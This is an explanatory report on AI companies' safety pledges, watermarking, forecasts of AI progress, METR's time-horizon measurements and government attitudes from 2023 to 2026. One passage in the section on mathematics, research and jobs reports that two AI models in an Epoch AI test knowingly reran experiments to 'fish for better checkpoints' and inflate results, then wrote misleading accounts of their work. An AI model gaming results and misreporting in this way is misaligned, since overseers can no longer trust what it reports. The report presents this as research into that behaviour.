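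On the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, acknowledged that the agreements defined no recourse if a company fell short. He nevertheless promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*.

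At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access.

In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company would publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy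 a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

### How far they kept the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

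A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. The average therefore reflects what outsiders could verify, and doesn't show that companies broke half their promises. Security for model weights had the lowest average, about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators.

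The commitment on labelling had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no pictures or sound automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. On paper, at least, the companies mostly did what they had said they would do about labelling.

Other evidence on the companies' conduct is weaker. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports that words for ideas associated with "responsible AI" made up 0.004% of three companies' technical documents, but engineers can test a model thoroughly without using such words.

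The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. When the deadline passed, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed at Seoul but still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026.

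Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and the study scored what companies promise, not what they do. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The median company could therefore have roughly tripled its score without promising anything that no competitor had already promised.

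Many of the frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which does not commit the company to taking it. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions appeared to weaken earlier commitments without clear justification. If they are right, those revisions did not meet the Seoul requirement to give public reasons.

Companies retreated most from their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, even though in February 2026 it had replaced commitments that bound it alone with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to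 follow on its own.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

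Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is a reasonable worry, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But competitors posed the same problem in May 2024, when all four companies signed the Seoul text, so either they hadn't thought the promise through or they promised more than they were willing to do. The Seoul text did give them some flexibility, because each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them.

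### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free, without publishing any information about safety testing. Nine days later Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Google published a six-page report about three weeks after the release and a longer one in late June.

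That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline for these reports, so Google could say that it had published one. But the White House text explains that users should understand the limits of the systems they use, and people had been using this one for weeks. Google could hardly argue that the model was too minor to count, having boasted that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins". The lawmakers had a better case on testing. At Seoul the companies had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing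 risks, and the lawmakers complained in the letter that Google had refused to confirm whether the institute was involved.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models did better on many tests. Whether this breached the White House commitments depends on what "current" means in their text. GPT-4.1 was probably covered if the word refers to July 2023, because the text names GPT-4 as an example of the frontier, but it was not covered if the word refers to the model's release date.

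The lawmakers' letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, publish reports on a fixed timetable and name the outside testers. A promise with those details would have left much less room for dispute.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word (strictly, a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. One well-known type of watermark changes the draw slightly:

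1. A program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, favoured and unfavoured. The division looks random and changes at every word.
2. The program raises the probability of the favoured words and then draws as usual. If the favoured half had 50% of the probability and the program doubles its weight, it now has two-thirds.
3. A detector that holds the same key repeats the division at each word and counts how many favoured words the text contains.

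A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, so 200 words of their writing will contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the watermarked model uses 65% favoured words, it will use 130 in 200, and the chance that a person would reach 130 by luck is about 1 in 75,000. In a 20-word passage, 65% is only 13 words, and people will use 13 or more about 13% of the time. The detector therefore needs a reasonably long text.

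It also needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off trades one kind of error against the other. These figures follow from the same invented example:

| Length and cut-off | Human texts wrongly flagged | Watermarked texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, flag at 120 favoured | 1 in 350 | 6% |
| 200 words, flag at 130 favoured | 1 in 75,000 | 47% |
| 400 words, flag at 240 favoured | 1 in 27,000 | Under 2% |

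The method works only where the model has a choice of words. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, give the example of a request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, which has one right answer and so leaves no room for a mark. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, explain that computer code usually carries a weaker watermark than a story for the same reason. Pictures, sound and video leave far more room. Susser and colleagues add that some recent text schemes come with a mathematical proof that nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text, so the mark need not make the writing worse.

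Companies can also store a signed record of a file's origin in its metadata, the descriptive information saved with the file. This record gives firm evidence instead of a probability, but it is easily lost or removed, and its absence proves nothing unless nearly everyone uses such records.

In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested how well watermarks from Google and Meta survived ordinary changes to the content. For text and sound, the detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 original samples but only 1 of 20 altered ones. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered samples. With only five originals of each kind, the tests are too small to give reliable rates, and the researchers had to run some of the schemes on substitute models because they didn't have access to the companies' own detectors. Still, the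 gap between text and images is very large and in the direction the theory predicts.

### From pledge to law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content. Its definition of watermarking covered text and described the embedded information as "typically difficult to remove". President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, though his administration's AI Action Plan still proposes a voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes.

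The European Union and California passed laws requiring AI providers to mark their systems' output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks, made with methods that are reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in their output, offer visible ones and supply a public detection tool. The hidden marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as is feasible, and each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. Article 50 takes effect in August 2026, according to Susser and colleagues, and California postponed its own act to match.

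On that timetable both laws applied by late 2026, but neither the EU nor California had said how much alteration a mark must survive. The EU's code of practice doesn't recommend any one technique because none yet meets all four of Article 50's requirements by itself. Providers use their own tests until common ones exist. Nemecek and colleagues don't blame the legislators for leaving out numbers. The US Clean Air Act likewise leaves pollution limits to the Environmental Protection Agency, but nobody has yet set the equivalent standards for watermarks.

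Fábrega and colleagues compared the wider policy debate with what the technology can do. They collected 49 documents from January 2022 to January 2025, mostly American, of which 43 were bills or laws. Two researchers labelled the contents, with a high level of agreement, and the team drew out ten trends. Several show legislators asking for things that watermarks can't provide:

- Fourteen bills made model providers responsible for marking content, and all of them stated the duty so broadly that a provider might have to mark every output. Read literally, this can be impossible, as the *Moby-Dick* example shows. Computer scientists instead promise a mark only when certain conditions hold.
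- Fourteen bills required some kind of invisible mark, but only two mentioned how anyone would detect it.
- Ten documents asked for marks that are hard to remove. None dealt with false alarms, although making a detector more sensitive usually produces more of them.
- Seven bills banned removing marks, which could make ordinary handling of files an offence, along with research into how reliable the marks are.

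Only seven of the 43 bills became law, and most of the others expired at the end of a legislative session. Courts would probably not enforce an impossible reading of the seven, but those laws have similar problems. Colorado, for example, requires people who use AI in certain election material to record the tool and the time of creation in the file's metadata, which most users wouldn't know how to do.

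### Measuring a whole website instead of one essay

Susser and colleagues think critics and legislators have both asked watermarks to do the wrong job. A university accusing a student or a court examining a recording needs to know whether one particular item came from AI, while a music service or a website for scientific papers may want to know what share of its content comes from AI and whether that share is growing. They compare measuring this share to testing sewage to track a disease through a town without testing each resident.

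The table shows why this job is easier. Suppose a website receives 100,000 passages of 200 words, 10,000 of them watermarked, and flags every passage with at least 120 favoured words. It catches about 9,400 of the watermarked passages and wrongly flags about 260 of the 90,000 human ones. If the site punishes everyone it flags, it punishes about 260 innocent people. If it only needs the total number of watermarked passages, it can use the two known error rates to correct its 9,660 flags to almost exactly 10,000.

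The estimate covers only text from providers that use watermarks, so it misses text from anyone who runs an unmarked model at home. A more serious problem is that the error rates are known only for unaltered text. Susser and colleagues argue that the detector is largely accurate by construction, because the same scheme controls both the mark and the test. But if people edit much of what they post, the site will undercount AI text by an unknown amount. The site could still detect a trend if editing habits stayed about the same.

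### Who overpromised?

Officials went further than the companies on labelling. The White House announcement said that earning trust meant "making it easy for users to tell" whether audio and visual content was original, altered or AI-generated. The commitment in the same announcement covered only each company's own new systems, and even perfect marks would not show that an unmarked photograph was genuine. Some press reports went further still. Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content* included text in the content that companies would watermark, although the commitment covered only audio and visual content.

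The companies had offered "robust" mechanisms, a strong claim for the technology of 2023, though it has held up fairly well for images. OpenAI built a text watermark but chose not to release it, which broke no promise because it had never pledged to mark text. It cited false alarms, how easily people could remove the mark, and the stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language. In a survey, 30% of its users had also said they would stop using ChatGPT if it marked its text. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a text watermark that operates only in the EU or for customers who ask for it, which suggests that Article 50 influenced the decision more than any improvement in the technology did.

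Researchers were the least to blame for the overpromising, though not blameless. Those who design watermarks state the conditions under which the watermarks work, and the bills seldom included those conditions. But Susser and colleagues describe enthusiasts who presented watermarks as a dependable way to identify individual items, so some of the overconfidence came from people who knew the technology.

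The companies themselves overpromised on pausing. They chose the wording at Seoul knowing they had competitors, and no official had to exaggerate it.

### Outside checking

The British lawmakers who accused Google of a breach of trust did not turn against AI researchers in general. They wanted Google to name the government agencies and independent testers that had examined its models, which suggests that they still trusted such testers. Their letter is modest evidence, since it came from a campaign group and had sixty signatures, but AI laws point the same way. The EU now uses companies' safety frameworks to judge compliance with the AI Act, and under California's frontier AI law, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

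*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways for an outside reviewer to check whether a company is following its framework. The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, turn the commitments into a list of specific controls to test, as auditors do in finance, or rate how well developed the company's processes are. Grading the text directly takes the least preparation, but the result depends heavily on the reviewer's interpretation when the wording is vague. For example, if a company says only that it "may consider" a pause, a reviewer cannot show that it broke its commitment by not pausing.

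Stelling and colleagues found little provision for independent oversight in the twelve frameworks. Seven companies scored zero even for internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had committed to third-party audits, but Google DeepMind and Meta still needed to set up audits of their frameworks.

In the United States, accredited private laboratories test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, and a government agency validates the results. Nemecek and colleagues propose a similar system of independent testing for watermarks, with penalties for companies that fall short. They add that regulators can't set a pass mark until there are agreed benchmarks.

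## Forecasts of advanced AI and how governments received them, 2023–2026

While AI companies were promising the White House that they would behave responsibly, their leaders were also telling governments how powerful AI would become, how soon, and what harm it might do. Some of these forecasts missed their dates, and others may yet come true. Several outside forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. Governments lost interest in AI safety during the same period, but mostly before the best-known forecasts fell due, so disappointment over missed forecasts can explain only a little of the change.

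### What governments heard

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". His warning had no date or threshold, so it could not be proved false and could not earn anyone much trust. In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same subcommittee a more definite forecast. He testified that AI could so far supply only some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack, but that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI would supply the rest to many more people.

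Amodei's forecasts became bolder in 2025. In March he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank whose members include many former officials, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The same month, in response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, Anthropic advised the government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. In May Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

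In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Vice-President JD Vance said in May that he had read it.

Other people expected much less. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, forecasters with strong records gave AI an average 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. In August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to general disappointment, many commentators concluded that AI progress was levelling off.

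| Claim | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: substantial risk that AI will help many more people to mount biological attacks | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | No publicly known attack; experts disagree about the risk |
| Tournament: 2.3% or 8.6% chance of an Olympiad gold | End of 2025 | Far too cautious: AI did it in July 2025 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, though AI now writes most code at the leading laboratories |
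| Anthropic: AI equals Nobel prizewinners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Extraordinary in mathematics, weak in research judgement |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over AI research | During 2027 | Not due; its writers think events are ahead of the story |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs gone | 2026 to 2030 | Not due |
| Commentators after GPT-5: progress is levelling off | No date | Wrong so far |

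The forecast about code is the most clearly wrong, because people still wrote most of the world's software in September 2025. Amodei may have generalized from his own company to the whole industry. Developers can easily make this mistake, and officials would have trouble spotting it.

### METR's time horizons

To judge the claims about progress, an official needs some way to measure it. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation works as follows:

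1. METR estimates how long a skilled professional needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks it pays people to do them and times them. For the rest it uses experts' estimates or times recorded during quality checks.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
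4. The 50% horizon is the length of task at which the curve gives the model an even chance.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task, and its odds of success double each time the task gets half as long (an invented rate). Its odds are then two to one, or 67%, on a task of two and a half hours, and four to one, or 80%, on a task of 75 minutes. Its 50% horizon is therefore five hours and its 80% horizon is 75 minutes. A company that can't tolerate many mistakes should care more about the shorter figure.

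METR's time horizon for the best models was about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes that August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours by the start of 2026, and Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February. By then the measurements had become uncertain because, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Some press coverage put the figure higher, with Faisal (2026) writing in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* of tasks that take a person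 about a working week.

These figures contradict the idea that AI levelled off in 2025, but they also fall well short of what some people expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, only somewhat faster than the 185 days in 2024.

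Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, had the opposite experience. In January 2026 she guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess and within the range she had thought likely, which ran from 15 hours to 40, or about a working week. Because METR had changed the tasks, nobody can be certain whether her guess or her later doubts about it were right.

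### Mathematics, research and jobs

Cautious forecasters did worst in mathematics. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

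Not long before, Gebru and Bender (2026) had argued in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'Superintelligence' Near?") that the AI results in mathematics that companies celebrated that summer were less original than they looked. That may be true of those results, but it doesn't fit a proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years.

AI did much worse when it had to invent a new method and judge for itself whether the method worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for the later stages of training an AI model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Human researchers had recently published a good technique that neither model had seen.

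On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, although their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't match its result.

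Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they also call recent progress exceptionally fast. The test was demanding because it compared the models with a published success, which most human researchers with the same budget would probably also have failed to match. The models' misleading write-ups are more worrying, because a laboratory would have to check everything such a system reported.

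METR found a similar weakness in its November report. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models were at least close to METR's standard for designing tests, though the best models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

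Another METR report from the same month seems hard to reconcile with these results. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. The *AI 2027* team took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put the world five months ahead of their story. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that during 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

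Both findings can be true, because a laboratory can double its pace by having AI write the code and run the experiments while people choose which ideas to try. The forecast for 2027 assumes that AI will soon choose the ideas too, and Epoch's test gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

AI appears to be improving fast at paid work, from a low level. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two leading models scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch's own office work. Neither result shows how many people a firm would dismiss, and METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate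 all jobs. METR's timings come from people new to a project, and most work involves other people and has no answer that a program can check.

Many readers of METR's graph have ignored these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the white-collar workforce. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters had estimated from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real use and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 110 times as long. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against applying a trend in tidy tasks to office work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks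 wrongly.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. Fifteen months later, the same series of summits met in Paris as the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" (quoted in Whittlestone, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*). The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

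Other institutions changed in the same direction. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the word "safety" doesn't appear in the 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had asked developers to test for biological threats.

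Kraus names four causes, and failed forecasts are not among them:

- *A change of government.* Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. Some Republicans see "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation, and the new administration also objected to foreign rules for American technology companies.
- *Rivalry with China.* In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that caused record losses in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a prominent Trump donor called it AI's "Sputnik moment".
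- *Pressure from industry.* France had proposed in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it opposed such rules. In between, French founders had started the AI company Mistral, and one of them was a former minister for digital affairs who warned that the Act could kill it.
- *The success of AI itself.* Revenues were growing quickly, and workers were finding the tools useful.

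France's reversal is the best evidence that the American election does not explain the whole shift, because it came a year earlier. Disappointment with GPT-5 cannot be the cause either, since the model appeared six months after the Paris summit. Officials could in principle have been reacting to the fact that the harms they had heard about at Bletchley did not occur in 2024. But Kraus's fourth cause is evidence against this, because AI made governments less cautious partly by working better than they had expected, the reverse of what happened with machine translation in the 1960s.

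### The White House after GPT-5

Days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the "doomers" had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence (Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, their makers kept overtaking each other, and each was developing its own strengths. He called the situation "Goldilocks" but said it "could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

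Sacks was right about the competition, which was still close in late 2026. But *AI 2027*, the best-known story of the kind he described, puts the take-off in 2027, so a disappointing product in August 2025 couldn't refute it. He also called forecasts of mass job losses as overhyped as human-level AI, only three months after Amodei had made one that allowed up to five years.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI, even though progress was still rapid. It partly blamed OpenAI for giving a modest advance a name that promised a large one. This fits a familiar pattern in which a developer's overpromise hurts people who did not make it. The case that the launch caused such harm is weaker than it looks, however, because the administration had already been hostile to AI safety for months.

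Sacks's later criticisms depended less on the record of forecasts. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In January 2026 he argued that pessimism could cause America to lose its race with China (Fortune 2026). In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). By then METR's horizon had grown several-fold since GPT-5, but Sacks's opposition to regulation had not softened. Forecasts seem to have given him an argument in 2025 but not to have been the reason for his view.

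### What security officials believe

The White House's position is a poor guide to what other officials think. Between April and July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put 70 questions to 111 national security practitioners and experts, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people then serving in government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected systems resembling human-level AI within a few years, and superintelligence soon after. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by people losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

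Seventy percent said AI already meaningfully increased the risk from biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found this surprising. She said that the people she talks to who build AI models for biology or have laboratory experience agree much less about the danger.

These respondents don't represent officials in general. About 93% had worked on AI policy, and people willing to answer 70 questions about AI probably think it matters more than their colleagues do. The survey also opened just after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking had alarmed governments. Without an earlier survey of the same people, nobody can tell whether their trust in AI researchers had risen or fallen. Still, there is little sign in their answers that missed forecasts had made them stop believing the warnings.

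AI researchers sound calmer than company leaders and safety campaigners. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an international survey that asked researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% were about a threat to human existence, 4% about the control of AI systems, and 5.1% about hype. Since the question asked only for the greatest worry, a researcher could think extinction quite possible and still answer "unemployment". But an official who has heard mainly from company leaders and campaigners may be surprised at how few researchers put extinction first.

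### Do unfulfilled warnings discredit the people who give them?

Sacks's post is a version of a common charge against safety researchers, that the disaster they predicted hasn't come and officials should now ignore them. Some people who share the researchers' worries partly agree, and fear that a vivid story with dates, such as *AI 2027*, will damage the field's credibility if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

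The usual reply is that a warning isn't refuted just because the harm hasn't happened yet. This holds for modest warnings. Suppose an official thinks a warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe per decade is as likely to be right as wrong, and that if it is wrong there is no danger. Even if the warning is right, there is a 97% chance of three years without a catastrophe, so after three such years the official's belief in it should fall only from 50% to 49%. If the warning had been of a 50% chance within three years, the official's belief should fall to 33%.

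The reply works for people who gave low odds or distant dates, but much less well for those who said disaster was probable and near. But if quiet years can't count against a warning, officials need some other reason to believe it, and the best one is a prediction about something that would happen before the disaster.

Specialists could test Amodei's 2023 warning without waiting for an attack, because it concerned what AI would be able to explain to would-be attackers. In May 2025, within the period he had forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give substantial help to would-be attackers with basic technical training. But the company was judging its own chief executive's forecast, and being unable to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one. Such safeguards may also have prevented the harm that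 would have confirmed the warning.

The arithmetic describes how an official should respond. Whether people in fact punish false alarms more harshly is a matter for experiments.

### Publishing results that conflict

METR has had to decide how to handle conflicting evidence from its own research. In 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them faster.

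The result seemed to conflict with the time horizons, which showed AI completing tasks that take people an hour or two, but the two studies measured different things. METR's horizon tests compare AI with skilled people who are new to the project, on self-contained problems that a program can score, while in the experiment AI had to help experts with code they had worked on for years.

METR found in a study that AI had slowed programmers down, and later explained that it had considered playing this result down. Many of its staff think that AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared, and they suspected that the slowdown wouldn't hold for other kinds of work or for later models. METR could have titled the main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup", a finding with stronger statistical support. But playing down the slowdown would work only if the researchers were right about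 what matters, and if they were overestimating AI, it would mislead everyone. METR chose a title that said AI had slowed the programmers down, and put the study's conditions in the title and subtitle because it expected people to share the graph without reading anything else.

Many readers took METR's time horizons to cover all kinds of work, although the paper discussed the limits at length. METR wished it had stated those limits more clearly in its blog post. It accepts that putting accuracy first sometimes means giving up chances to have more influence. This is close to what Pielke calls honest brokerage, and it helps that METR doesn't sell AI models.

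METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This doesn't reverse METR's 2025 result, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

METR can't always publish as freely as it did in 2025. Its report on the pace of research at Anthropic relied on the company's internal information, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted some of it. An official who wants to know whether AI is already speeding up its own development has to trust METR and Anthropic for part of the answer.

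## Experiments on whether failed claims reduce trust

Missed promises in the historical cases coincided with budget cuts, rivalries and changes of management, so it is hard to tell how much damage the promises did by themselves. Ideally, an experiment would isolate that damage by telling a randomly chosen half of a group of officials that a developer's promise had failed, then checking whether that half gave less weight to evidence from a different researcher. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Researchers have instead tested some of the steps between a failed promise and lost influence, mostly on members of the public.

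### Officials who learned that a programme had failed

The closest test on officials concerns 529 plans, the tax-free college savings accounts run by American states. Many states offer families a small sum to open one. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, first tested whether the money works. With the Illinois treasurer's office, they emailed 150,000 residents, offering a deposit of $10, $50, $100 or nothing for opening an account. Over half the recipients opened the email, but only 21 opened an account. One of them had been offered $10, eleven $50 and nine $100, and none had been in the group offered nothing. The larger sums probably had some effect, since 20 sign-ups against none is unlikely to be luck, but they produced only about one sign-up per 3,750 emails, which is useless to a state.

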